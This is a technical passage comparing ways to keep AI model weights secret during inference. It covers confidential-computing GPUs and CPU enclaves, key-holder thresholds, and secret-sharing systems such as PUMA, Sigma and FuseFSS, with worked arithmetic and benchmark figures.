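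### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes part of each result. The GPUs then add up these parts over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, while the weights stay in place. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, whereas the Hopper mode for eight GPUs leaves it unencrypted.

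Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink bandwidth by about 10 to 18%, and that small writes from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. By contrast, a respondent in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* said that performance would not degrade, because dedicated hardware encrypts the data at close to the connection's full speed.

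The effect of this overhead on the user depends on how long the GPUs wait for each other. Prefill sends the intermediate results for the whole prompt over NVLink, so the GPUs wait on bandwidth. Decode sends far less per pass, and most of the transfer overlaps with reading the weights from memory. The loss therefore shrinks as answers get longer and decode takes up more of the total time. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, it fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. The last figure comes from a single run, and repeated measurements gave a loss nearer 3%.

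CUDA graphs don't reduce this cost, because the same data still has to cross NVLink. Using fewer GPUs helps if the model fits. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight and lost half as much to confidential mode. Another option is to avoid splitting the attention layers across GPUs. In a test with short answers and a larger model whose attention layers weren't split, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a different model with split attention, it rose from 9.0% to 14.5%.

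Models that need more than one server are harder to protect. GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read GPU memory directly, does not work in confidential mode, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Jain and colleagues add that NVIDIA's protection does not encrypt network traffic between racks, so the owner's software has to encrypt it. Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, extends the protected NVLink domain to a full rack, which allows much larger models to stay inside one domain.

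### Loading speed and memory

Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode, although it happens only at startup. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second over PCIe for each GPU. Encryption on the CPU is the bottleneck, because each GPU's connection uses only one CPU core at a time. Adding threads made loading slower. Elsewhere in their paper, they report 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, against 51.6 without it, and they do not explain why the two confidential-mode figures differ.

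MiniMax-M2.7 takes roughly 115 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, or about 14 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs. If all eight load in parallel, the transfer takes about 1.4 seconds at the higher speed and 4 seconds at the lower one. Reading the file from disk or over a network may well take longer. The slow link becomes a serious problem only if the model doesn't fit in GPU memory and the server has to keep loading weights while it answers requests.

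Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes on each B200, which has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. It needs no second copy of the model on the GPU, and it did not increase power consumption. Slower configurations drew less power because the GPU was often idle.

### CPU enclaves and the H100

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the older Llama 2 models on Intel processors and on an H100. A processor can run a small model acceptably without a GPU, and it encrypts its memory. On a single processor, TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7% compared with running directly on the hardware. Ordinary virtualization accounted for 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points of this. The B200 comparison excludes virtualization overhead because its baseline also runs in a virtual machine.

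Encryption adds overhead every time the CPU enclave reads weights from memory. During decode, which is limited by memory speed, this overhead recurs with every token. A GPU that keeps plaintext in its own memory avoids it, which is one reason its total overhead can be so low.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not fit in the memory attached to one CPU, and with two CPUs the overhead of TDX rose to between 12 and 24%. The connection between the CPUs encrypts all traffic, and the TDX software did not apply instructions about which CPU's memory to use. With SGX, Intel's enclave for single programs, the overhead reached 230%.

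On the H100, a model with 7 billion parameters lost between 4.4 and 7.5% of its throughput, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. This suggests that Blackwell may have roughly halved the overhead, but the studies used different models and software. Chrapek and colleagues also rented separate confidential and ordinary machines, so they could not pair their runs on one server as Asad and Grunseid did. With vLLM, a model of similar size lost 33% on the B200, far more than on the H100. A faster GPU finishes each pass sooner, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time, but neither study tested whether this explains the gap.

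Chrapek and colleagues recommend CPU enclaves for small models with the strictest security needs. They found these enclaves cheaper per token than a confidential H100 when few requests arrive at once. Memory encryption protects the weights against someone who taps the memory chips. But the processor still decrypts them to use them, so a flaw in the vendor's protections that lets an attacker read the virtual machine's memory would expose the weights.

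### Why more key holders do not protect loaded weights

An attacker who can read the serving enclave's memory can copy the plaintext weights without the key or its holders. If the owner raises the threshold for releasing the key from three of five holders to seven of ten, an attacker must compromise seven holders instead of three to steal the key, but can still steal the weights with one successful attack on the running server.

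Spreading the key holders over several vendors doesn't change this either. The serving enclave still depends on both its processor's vendor and NVIDIA, and a suitable flaw in either company's chip can expose the complete model. If the owner runs some servers on Intel processors and others on AMD, the attacker can choose whichever is easier to break, because every server holds the same weights. Vendor diversity therefore weakens a group of serving enclaves, even though it strengthens the key holders.

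After a vendor break, the holders can refuse to release the key to new enclaves on the affected hardware. If the serving software requires regular renewal, they can also make honest servers stop and erase their weights. These measures limit how long the weights remain exposed, but they cannot retrieve a copy that the attacker has already made.

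## PUMA: a language model run on secret-shared weights

In PUMA, three computing parties hold the weights as secret shares and calculate every token jointly, so the plaintext weights are never in one place, unlike in a serving enclave. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, wanted to protect users' prompts as well as the weights. In *PUMA*, they described what they believed was the first joint computation of this kind on a model with 7 billion parameters.

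### Three terms, two at each party

PUMA splits every number x into three random terms such that x = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ modulo 2⁶⁴. Each party receives two of the three terms.

| Party | Holds | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | x₀ and x₁ | x₂ |
| P₁ | x₁ and x₂ | x₀ |
| P₂ | x₂ and x₀ | x₁ |

Cryptographers call this 2-out-of-3 replicated secret sharing. A single party learns nothing about x, because the term it lacks is equally likely to be any number. Any two parties together hold all three terms and can recover x.

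Because of the replication, each party stores two 64-bit numbers for each weight, or 16 bytes, while an ordinary server usually uses 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes at each party instead of 14 gigabytes on one server.

In return, the parties can compute every cross term of a product locally. With three terms for each factor, the product xy expands into nine small products, and for each of them some party holds both factors:

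- P₀ computes z₀ = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀
- P₁ computes z₁ = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁
- P₂ computes z₂ = x₂y₂ + x₂y₀ + x₀y₂

These three lines contain each of the nine products exactly once, so z₀ + z₁ + z₂ = xy. The parties have not sent any messages yet.

However, each party now has only one term of the result and needs two for the next operation. Each party must therefore pass its term to a neighbour, but it cannot send the term unaltered. If P₀ sent z₀ to P₂, which already has x₀ and y₀, P₂ would get an equation linking x₁ and y₁, the two terms it lacks.

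The parties prevent this by adding masks, which are random numbers that sum to zero. They can produce the masks without sending anything, because during set-up each pair of parties agrees on a secret seed that generates the same stream of random-looking numbers for both. Each party belongs to two pairs, so it has two streams, and it subtracts one from the other to get its mask. Across the three masks, every number is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero.

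In the earlier example, two parties could not compute 77 × 50 modulo 256 locally. Here, the owner splits 77 into the shares 200, 30 and 103, and 50 into the shares 90, 15 and 201, which add up to the original values modulo 256.

| | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of 77 | 200, 30 | 30, 103 | 103, 200 |
| Terms of 50 | 90, 15 | 15, 201 | 201, 90 |
| Local result | 148 | 89 | 29 |
| Mask | 100 | 50 | 106 |
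| Masked result | 248 | 139 | 135 |
| Number received | 139 from P₁ | 135 from P₂ | 248 from P₀ |

P₀'s local result, for example, is 200 × 90 + 200 × 15 + 30 × 90 = 23,700, which is 148 modulo 256. The three masked results add up to 522, which is 10 modulo 256, as is the product 77 × 50 = 3,850. The multiplication took one round, in which each party sent one number, and every party again holds two of three terms.

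### From one product to a whole matrix

A transformer layer multiplies a matrix X of intermediate values, with one row per token, by a matrix W of weights. Each entry of the output is a sum of many products. Because addition is local, a party can add up all its local results for an entry before it masks and sends anything. P₀ computes

Z₀ = X₀W₀ + X₀W₁ + X₁W₀

and sends one masked number for each entry of Z₀, however many products went into that entry.

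Suppose X has m rows and n columns, and W has n rows and k columns. W contains nk weights, but each party sends only mk numbers, one for each entry of the output. Doubling n therefore doubles the number of weights and the local arithmetic without adding any traffic.

Many of the weight matrices in LLaMA-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, are 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights each. For each of these matrices, each party sends 4,096 eight-byte numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes. The party's shares of the matrix take up 268 megabytes and never leave its memory. Bigger models cause more traffic because they have more layers and wider outputs, but doubling the width of a square matrix quadruples its weights and only doubles the traffic.

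The arithmetic is heavier too. Each party computes three matrix products instead of one, or two if it first adds W₀ and W₁, so the three parties together do at least six times the work of an ordinary server. They also calculate with 64-bit integers, while AI chips get most of their speed from much shorter numbers.

### Fractions and truncation

The sharing scheme works on whole numbers, but weights are mostly small fractions. PUMA multiplies each value by 2¹⁸, or 262,144, and rounds the result, so 1.5 becomes 393,216. This is a fixed-point format with 18 fractional bits. The product of two such numbers contains the factor 2¹⁸ twice, so the parties must divide it by 2¹⁸ to restore the format. Without this step, called truncation, the numbers would soon outgrow 64 bits.

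The parties cannot simply divide their own terms. In a small version with arithmetic modulo 256 and four fractional bits, they would have to divide by 16. Suppose the secret is 48, shared as 200 + 30 + 74. The right answer is 3, but dividing each term and rounding down gives 12 + 1 + 4 = 17. The terms add up to 304, which is 256 more than the secret. Dividing that extra 256 by 16 adds 16 to the answer, and rounding down takes away 2. In PUMA's format, the same mistake would change a value by about 268 million.

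One standard remedy uses a random number r that nobody knows. Suppose r is 21, and the parties hold shares of r and of 21 / 16 rounded down, which is 1. They reveal 48 − 21 = 27, which reveals nothing about 48 because r is random. Dividing 27 by 16 and rounding down gives 1, and adding the shared 1 gives 2, one less than the correct 3. PUMA's truncation can also be off by one in either direction, but with 18 fractional bits one unit is only about 0.000004.

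In a matrix product, the parties truncate each output entry once, after adding up its products. The work of truncation therefore also depends on the size of the output.

### Why the other functions cost more

Transformers also need comparisons, exponentials, divisions and square roots, which are not sums or products. On ordinary hardware, these steps take little time compared with the matrix products. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 cryptographic systems and reports that non-linear functions account for most of the overhead in such systems.

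Even a simple comparison takes several more rounds than a multiplication, which takes one. To find out whether x is negative, the parties need its top bit. That bit depends on the carries from all the lower bits when the three terms are added. No party can see all three terms, so the parties have to turn them into shared bits and add them with a circuit of logical operations. Each layer of AND operations takes a round, and working out the carries of a 64-bit sum takes at least six layers.

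Softmax appears in every attention layer. It turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Software first subtracts the largest score to keep the numbers small, and finding that score takes a series of comparisons. PUMA takes advantage of the fact that no score is above zero afterwards, and replaces the exponential with

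e^x ≈ (1 + x/32)³²

The parties can compute the 32nd power by squaring five times. For x = −1, the formula gives 0.362, and the true value is 0.368. For x below −14, PUMA uses zero, because e^−14 is too small to represent with 18 fractional bits. The parties also compute the reciprocal of the sum once and multiply every exponential by it, which avoids a separate division for each one.

GeLU is a function that many transformers apply between two matrix products. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. Its usual formula contains a hyperbolic tangent, which is expensive to compute on shares. PUMA uses simpler pieces:

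| Input x | Value that PUMA uses |
|---|---|
| Below −4 | 0 |
| From −4 to −1.95 | A polynomial of degree 3 |
| From −1.95 to 3 | A polynomial of degree 6 |
| Above 3 | x |

At x = 1, the approximation gives 0.833 instead of 0.841, and the largest error anywhere is about 0.014. The parties must not learn which piece applies, since that would reveal something about x. So they evaluate every piece and use three secret comparisons to produce a shared bit for each. The bit is 1 for the right piece and 0 for the others, so multiplying each piece by its bit removes the wrong ones. PUMA treats SiLU, a similar function in LLaMA-7B, the same way but with different boundaries.

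Normalization rescales each token's values to keep them in a similar range, which requires dividing by a square root. PUMA computes one inverse square root per token and multiplies all of that token's values by it.

In the journal version of *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured each function on a block of 128 × 1,024 values over two networks. The fast network carried 5 gigabits per second with a round trip of 1.5 milliseconds, and the slow one 400 megabits per second with a round trip of 10 milliseconds.

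| Function | Traffic | Time on fast network | Time on slow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 54.5 MB | 0.46 s | 2.33 s |
| Softmax | 35.1 MB | 0.55 s | 2.51 s |
| Normalization | 8.1 MB | 0.13 s | 0.79 s |

By comparison, a matrix product with the same number of outputs needs about 3 megabytes in total before truncation. The approximations already save a good deal, since the standard softmax in SecretFlow-SPU, the software PUMA runs on, required 175.5 megabytes for the same block.

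Looking up a token's starting values is also slow, though this step is normally trivial. Because the prompt is secret, the parties compare the token's number with every entry in the vocabulary. This took 7.9 seconds for a 128-token text on the fast network. An owner who only wants to protect the weights could let the parties see the prompt, so that each could read its shares of the token's row directly. The intermediate values would still have to stay secret, because anyone who sees enough inputs and outputs of a matrix product can solve for the weights.

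### LLaMA-7B at three minutes per token

Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on three Alibaba Cloud servers, each with 128 processor threads, 1 terabyte of memory and no GPUs. According to the journal version, the network had a bandwidth of 20 gigabits per second and a round-trip time of 0.15 milliseconds. The timings are from the 2023 preprint and are unchanged in the journal version.

| Prompt | Tokens generated | Time | Traffic |
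|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1 | 122 s | 0.91 GB |
| 8 tokens | 1 | 200 s | 1.79 GB |
| 8 tokens | 2 | 365 s | 3.86 GB |

Generating the second token after the 8-token prompt took another 164 seconds and 2.06 gigabytes of traffic. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost 23 hours and about a terabyte of traffic.

Even this estimate is probably too low for the system as tested. Each prompt token accounts for about 0.22 gigabytes of traffic, and the second output token took about nine times as much. PUMA therefore seems to have reprocessed all eight prompt tokens and the first output token, instead of storing the earlier results as ordinary serving software does. If so, each further token would take longer than the one before. Storing the results could reduce the traffic per token to a fraction of a gigabyte.

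Most of the 164 seconds probably went into computation and other work on the servers rather than communication between them. Sending 2.06 gigabytes over a single 20-gigabit connection takes less than a second, and even 100,000 rounds at 0.15 milliseconds each would add only 15 seconds. Dong and colleagues do not break down the time, but they expect GPUs and shorter number formats to reduce it to seconds. The rounds would add much more time if the servers were far apart.

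The preprint also covers smaller models, which ran on servers with 32 processor threads and a slower network. These include BERT, which reads a whole text at once and classifies it. GPT-2 generates text, and its figures are for one new token.

| Model | Input | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 128 tokens | 33.9 s | 10.8 GB |
| BERT-large | 128 tokens | 73.7 s | 27.2 GB |
| GPT-2 base | 32 tokens | 15.5 s | 3.8 GB |
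| GPT-2 large | 32 tokens | 54.2 s | 12.0 GB |

LLaMA-7B has more than fifty times as many weights as GPT-2 base but caused only about twice as much traffic per prompt token. GPT-2 large, with roughly a ninth of LLaMA-7B's weights, caused more traffic per token than LLaMA-7B. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed in length, but it is consistent with the derivation above that the number of weights has little direct effect on traffic.

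PUMA was 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast as MPCFormer, an earlier three-party system, when neither used approximations that require retraining the model. *EncFormer* (2026) reports that an A100 GPU runs BERT-base without protection in about 4.5 milliseconds. PUMA took 33.9 seconds, about 7,500 times as long, partly because it ran on CPUs instead of a GPU.

PUMA barely affected the quality of the models' output. On three language tests, the scores of the BERT-type models changed by no more than 0.011. For LLaMA-7B, Dong and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It was 14.593 in plaintext and 14.528 under PUMA, but this test covered only 50 short passages.

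### Progress since 2023

Das and colleagues found that the largest model in their review had 13 billion parameters, and that this maximum had stopped growing. Most of the systems they examined ran much smaller models, about the size of BERT. They cautioned against ranking the systems by speed because they considered only one of the 1,891 pairs directly comparable. The others differed in their security assumptions, model changes or methods of measurement.

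*MPCache* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up, running PUMA's three-party protocols on a newer version of the same software. A 7-billion-parameter model took 75.5 seconds per token when it kept the stored results for all earlier tokens. Softmax takes longer as the text grows, so MPCache discards the stored results that matter least and uses only a small part of the rest for each new token.

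Picking tokens is difficult on shares because the parties must not see which ones they choose. In one example, selecting a quarter of 1,024 tokens individually took 4.8 seconds and 416 megabytes. MPCache groups neighbouring tokens into 64 clusters and selects whole clusters, which took 0.07 seconds and about 1 megabyte.

This reduced the time per token to between 36 and 58 seconds, depending on the task and on how much of the stored results the model kept. The effect on quality varied. When the model kept 5%, its score fell from 31.2 to 30.3 on one question-answering test and from 32.5 to 19.8 on a test of finding the right passage.

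Other approaches are faster on small models. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports 3 seconds for BERT-large with two GPUs, compared with 73.7 seconds for PUMA, but its figure excludes the time to prepare the randomness it needs. All of these systems are far slower than a serving enclave.

### What PUMA assumes, and what enclaves would change

PUMA keeps the weights secret only if at most one of the three parties is corrupt and that party is semi-honest. Any two parties can reconstruct every weight by pooling their shares. PUMA does not protect against a malicious party or hide the model's architecture.

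A larger group can tolerate more corrupt parties. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme based on Shamir's method, but its tests used image-recognition networks, not language models.

Dong and colleagues recommend placing the three parties with different cloud providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and consider it reasonable to assume these companies will not collude. PUMA uses no enclaves, so each provider can read the shares on its own machines, and any two could together recover the model.

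If the owner puts each party in a different vendor's enclave and sends the shares only after checking the attestations, two dishonest providers would have to break two kinds of enclave before they could read their machines' memory and combine the results. An attack that exposes the memory of one vendor's enclave would reveal only two of the three terms of every weight. Attestation would also support the semi-honest assumption, but only until an attacker can change the program inside an enclave.

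The three vendors must be independent. If two of the parties ran on Intel processors, one flaw at Intel could expose all three terms. Intel and AMD can cover two parties, and the third needs another vendor's enclave or a server that the model's owner controls, since PUMA allows the owner to act as one of the parties. If all three parties used NVIDIA GPUs to speed up the computation, each would hold its shares in NVIDIA memory, and a single flaw there could expose the whole model. PUMA's slow, CPU-only design avoids that problem.

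Without enclaves, the three parties need separate operators and therefore often separate data centres, which lengthens the delay in every round. Enclaves could let one operator host all three machines in the same building, because the owner relies on the vendors, rather than the operators, being independent. However, that operator would have physical access to every machine and could attack two of them in person.

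The enclaves themselves would probably slow the computation only a little. *SpliTEE* (2026), which is unrelated to Haller and colleagues' library of the same name, compares inference on a CPU with and without an Intel TDX enclave. Compared with a GPU, the CPU was 13 times slower outside the enclave and 14 times slower inside it, so the enclave added less than a tenth to the running time. But PUMA sends far more data between machines than an ordinary model does, and this test does not measure how long it takes to move that data in and out of an enclave.

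Replacing the shares from time to time, as Shamir proposed for keys, would stop an attacker who breaks one vendor's enclave this year and another's next year. The owner would have to replace a few bytes per holder for a key, but about 112 gigabytes at each party for a model of LLaMA-7B's size.

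## Sigma and FuseFSS: faster inference with prepared randomness

PUMA's three parties do almost all their work while the user waits. Two later systems do much of the work before any request arrives. A third machine, called the dealer, prepares correlated randomness in advance, and two GPU servers use it up as they compute the answer. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) runs models with up to 13 billion parameters this way. *FuseFSS*, by researchers at Huawei and the Technical University of Berlin, keeps most of Sigma and speeds up the non-linear functions.

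Both papers emphasize the online time, the time from a request's arrival to the answer. The preparation also takes time, storage and bandwidth, and the servers have to repeat it for every request.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Two servers with additive shares cannot compute the cross terms of a product on their own. The dealer can help by giving them a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c = ab. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal d = x − a and e = y − b to each other. These differences say nothing about x or y, because a and b are random. The product is then

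xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de

Both servers know d and e and have shares of a, b and c, so each can compute its share of the product locally. The table repeats the multiplication of 77 by 50 modulo 256, with a = 30, b = 12 and c = 360, which is 104 modulo 256.

| | Server 0 | Server 1 | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x | 200 | 133 | 77 |
| Share of y | 90 | 216 | 50 |
| Share of a | 100 | 186 | 30 |
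| Share of b | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share of c | 60 | 44 | 104 |
| Message for d | 100 | 203 | 47 |
| Message for e | 85 | 209 | 38 |
| Share of xy | 249 | 17 | 10 |

Server 0 computes 60 + 47 × 5 + 38 × 100 + 47 × 38 = 5,881, which is 249 modulo 256. Only one server may add the last term, so Server 1 leaves it out and gets 44 + 47 × 7 + 38 × 186 = 7,441, which is 17 modulo 256. The two shares add up to 266, which is 10 modulo 256, the correct product. The multiplication took one round, in which each server sent two numbers.

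The servers must then discard the triple. If they used the same a to hide another number x′, anyone could subtract one revealed difference from the other and learn x − x′.

Sigma and FuseFSS apply the same idea to every value in the model. The servers hold each value x only in masked form, x̂ = x + r, where r is a random mask that the dealer picked. Each server has a share of r, but neither has r itself.

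### Splitting a comparison into two keys

PUMA needs at least six rounds for the carries in one comparison. Function secret sharing avoids these rounds by splitting the comparison instead of the number. The dealer turns a function into two keys, one for each server. Each server evaluates its key on the same public input, and the two results are shares of the function's value. Neither key alone reveals the function.

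A small version works with tables. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 7 and those from 4 to 7 stand for negative values, so 6 means −2. The dealer picks the mask r = 3. A negative x then has a masked value of 7, 0, 1 or 2. The dealer writes a row of random bits for server 0 and, for server 1, a copy with the bits in those four positions flipped.

| Masked value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
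| Server 0's bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Server 1's bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For x = 6, the masked value is 9, which is 1 modulo 8. Both servers look up position 1, where one finds 0 and the other finds 1. The bits differ, so x is negative. Neither server knows this, because each has only its own bit. For x = 2, the masked value is 5 and both servers find 0, so x is not negative. The servers exchange no messages during the lookup.

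A full table for 50-bit numbers would have about 10¹⁵ entries. Real schemes compress it into a short list of random seeds, from which a server can compute any single entry. Gupta and colleagues' formula gives a key of about 700 bytes for finding the sign of a 50-bit number, more than a hundred times the size of the number. A server needs about 40 AES operations to evaluate the key, which GPUs do quickly. Like a triple, each key works for only one value. A transformer makes millions of comparisons in one pass, so the keys add up to many gigabytes.

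The two systems also use keys to look up entries in public tables. Sigma computes GeLU by replacing negative inputs with zero and subtracting a small correction. The correction matters only between −4 and 4 and is the same for x and −x, so a table of 256 entries is enough. FuseFSS uses one set of keys for all the comparisons in a function and another to fetch shares of the coefficients of the polynomial that applies to the input. PUMA instead evaluates every polynomial and cancels the ones that don't apply.

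### Measurements on two GPUs

Gupta and colleagues ran Sigma on two machines, each with an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, over a 9.4-gigabit local network. With 128 tokens of input, Llama2-7B took 23 seconds and Llama2-13B took 38 seconds, excluding the preparation. The servers exchanged 12 and 19 gigabytes, respectively. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Llama2-7B scored 69.92% under Sigma and 70.17% in ordinary software. PUMA took 200 seconds for an 8-token prompt, although it ran on CPUs and needed no dealer.

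*FuseFSS* tested both systems on the same hardware, with an RTX PRO 6000 (a Blackwell workstation card) in each server. The GPT-Neo model in the table has 1.3 billion parameters.

| Model | Tokens | Sigma, online | FuseFSS, online | FuseFSS keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 128 | 1.61 s | 1.15 s | 13.7 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 6.33 s | 5.12 s | 65.7 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 6.05 s | 5.57 s | 69.0 GB |
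| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.92 s | 8.93 s | 134.2 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16 | 6.52 s | 6.21 s | 83.1 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.48 s | 10.62 s | 160.0 GB |

For GPT-Neo, the FuseFSS servers exchanged 3.9 gigabytes online, and generating the keys took another 4.35 seconds. Sending the 65.7 gigabytes of keys over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 53 seconds, ten times the online time.

FuseFSS improves least on Sigma for the LLaMA models with short inputs, where it is only about 5 to 9% faster. It speeds up the non-linear functions but leaves the matrix products unchanged. On BERT-base, those functions took up 56% of Sigma's online time and 42% of FuseFSS's.

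Keys already on the server must still be copied to the GPU. In Sigma's run of BERT-large, this copy from the processor's memory took half the total time, and communication between the servers took another 28%. Enclaves could slow the copying further. At the speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured for copies to a B200 in confidential mode, copying GPT-Neo's keys would take between 6.6 and 19 seconds, more than the whole online time in the table.

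### When the weights are secret

*FuseFSS* treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. Its main purpose is to hide a user's prompt, and its new techniques apply to the non-linear functions, which work the same way whether or not the weights are public. Sigma hides the weights from the user, but in its basic arrangement the model's provider runs one server, which holds the weights in plaintext, and the user runs the other. This arrangement doesn't suit an owner who trusts neither server and so must hide the weights from both.

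Public weights make the matrix products easy. Each server multiplies its share of the intermediate values X by the weight matrix W, without messages or prepared randomness for the product. With secret weights, the servers need a matrix version of the Beaver triple. They know the masked matrices X̂ = X + A and Ŵ = W + B, and they hold shares of A, B and AB. The product is then

XW = (X̂ − A)(Ŵ − B) = X̂Ŵ − X̂B − AŴ + AB

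Each server can combine terms to get its share from two matrix products instead of one. It must also store Ŵ and its share of B, which takes 16 bytes per weight with 64-bit numbers, as much as a party in PUMA stores.

Ŵ contains one number for every weight, so sending it for each request would take a lot of bandwidth. For Llama2-7B, with Sigma's 48-bit numbers, Ŵ is about 40 gigabytes, so Gupta and colleagues' total of 12 gigabytes cannot include it.

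The servers can open Ŵ once and reuse it as long as the weights stay the same. *FuseFSS* forbids using one mask for two different values, because their masked forms would reveal the difference between them. Retrained weights therefore need a new B. Otherwise anyone with both masked versions could subtract them and see exactly how each weight changed. Every pass still needs a new mask A for the intermediate values and a new shared product AB.

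The key sizes suggest how much this would save. FuseFSS's keys for LLaMA-7B grow by 21 gigabytes from 16 to 32 tokens, or about 1.3 gigabytes per token. Extrapolating to zero tokens leaves about 47 gigabytes for LLaMA-7B and about 57 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Both come to roughly seven bytes per weight, which suggests that the keys include a share of B for the whole model. Servers that kept this part would need only the rest of the keys for each new pass.

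The online times follow a similar pattern, and a pass over a single token would take about 4.5 seconds. If the servers also stored the results for earlier tokens, a 500-token answer would take more than half an hour and use up roughly 0.7 terabytes of keys, or 24 terabytes if the dealer sent the shares of B again for every token. These estimates extrapolate from short inputs and leave out the growing overhead of softmax in longer texts.

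### The dealer

The dealer knows every mask, and both servers know every masked value. An attacker who controls the dealer and one server can subtract the masks and read the prompt, the intermediate values and the weights. To get the weights W, the attacker subtracts the dealer's mask B from the server's masked weights Ŵ. Two corrupt servers can do the same by adding their shares of B to recover the mask.

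The setting usually called "two-server inference" also includes a dealer, so the owner has three machines to keep apart. Because any two of them together expose the weights, the dealer and the two servers need hardware from three different vendors, as PUMA's parties do.

The attacker doesn't have to break into both machines at the same time. The dealer can erase the masks for intermediate values as soon as it has sent the keys, but it must keep B to compute AB for every future pass. An attacker who copied B from the dealer in January and Ŵ from a server in June would have the model. Replacing B regularly limits this risk, but each replacement requires sending a new masked copy of all the weights.

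The owner could act as the dealer, since it already knows the weights. But it would have to multiply a fresh A by B for every matrix in every pass, which is as much multiplication as the model requires. For LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens, FuseFSS took 5.1 seconds to generate the keys. An owner with secure machines fast enough to do this could run the model on them instead. Acting as the dealer makes more sense if the owner can prepare keys at quiet times, or if users don't want the owner to see their prompts.

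Gupta and colleagues note that the two servers can also generate the randomness themselves in a separate joint computation. This removes the dealer but adds work for the servers. Otak, another system for joint computation, splits the dealer's job among enclaves from different vendors.

### Bandwidth and delay

The 1.15 seconds for BERT-base is close to a best case. The servers exchanged 0.89 gigabytes in 0.13 seconds, or about 7 gigabytes per second, which is faster than most connections between separate machines. *FuseFSS* therefore also projects the time on two slower networks. Its formula adds the computing time, the time to send and receive the data, and one round-trip delay for each round.

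| | Local network | Wide-area network |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 1 GB/s | 400 MB/s |
| Round trip | 0.5 ms | 4 ms |
| Computing | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Sending and receiving | 1.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Waiting for rounds | 0.6 s | 4.5 s |
| Total | 3.4 s | 9.9 s |

The waiting times imply about 1,100 rounds for a model with 12 layers. Sigma needs about as many, so FuseFSS saves computation and traffic but hardly any rounds. A round trip of 4 milliseconds is short for a wide-area network. It would be realistic between data centres a few hundred kilometres apart, but not between servers on different continents.

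In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) examined longer distances and included the preparation. They ran both of Sigma's servers on one machine, counted the rounds and the data, and calculated the times for five networks. The table gives their results for one BERT-base request with 128 tokens.

| Round trip | Bandwidth | Online | Online and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
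| 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 2.3 s | 24 s |
| 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 33 s | 38 s |
| 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 34 s | 55 s |
| 70 ms | 70 MB/s | 47 s | 301 s |

Network delay accounts for most of the online time. With a delay of 70 milliseconds, raising the bandwidth from 1 to 50 gigabytes per second saves only one second. Preparation time depends mainly on bandwidth, because the dealer has to deliver about 18 gigabytes of keys, which takes more than four minutes at 70 megabytes per second.

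These figures imply about 450 rounds for Sigma, while the projections in *FuseFSS* imply about 1,130 for the same system and model. Estimates for long distances could therefore be off by a factor of two or more.

Sigma can be slower than older methods when preparation time is included. Huang and colleagues compared it with an improved version of CrypTen, a two-party system that computes non-linear functions on ordinary shares. On the local network with 1 gigabyte per second, CrypTen took 8.2 seconds online and 9.1 seconds in total, while Sigma took 2.3 seconds online and 24 seconds in total. The comparison favours CrypTen somewhat, because it uses a lightweight form of truncation that Gupta and colleagues describe as insecure.

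An operator can prepare keys overnight and store them, but storage space and disk speed limit how much this helps. Huang and colleagues simulated 200 batches of requests to a small image-recognition model, which needed 3.8 terabytes of keys in total. When the store of keys was too small, the servers had to wait for the dealer, and some jobs waited more than 300 seconds. Reading keys from a disk at 1 gigabyte per second also cut the throughput of BERT-base to 12% of its level with the keys in memory. Using several fast disks in parallel solves this problem.

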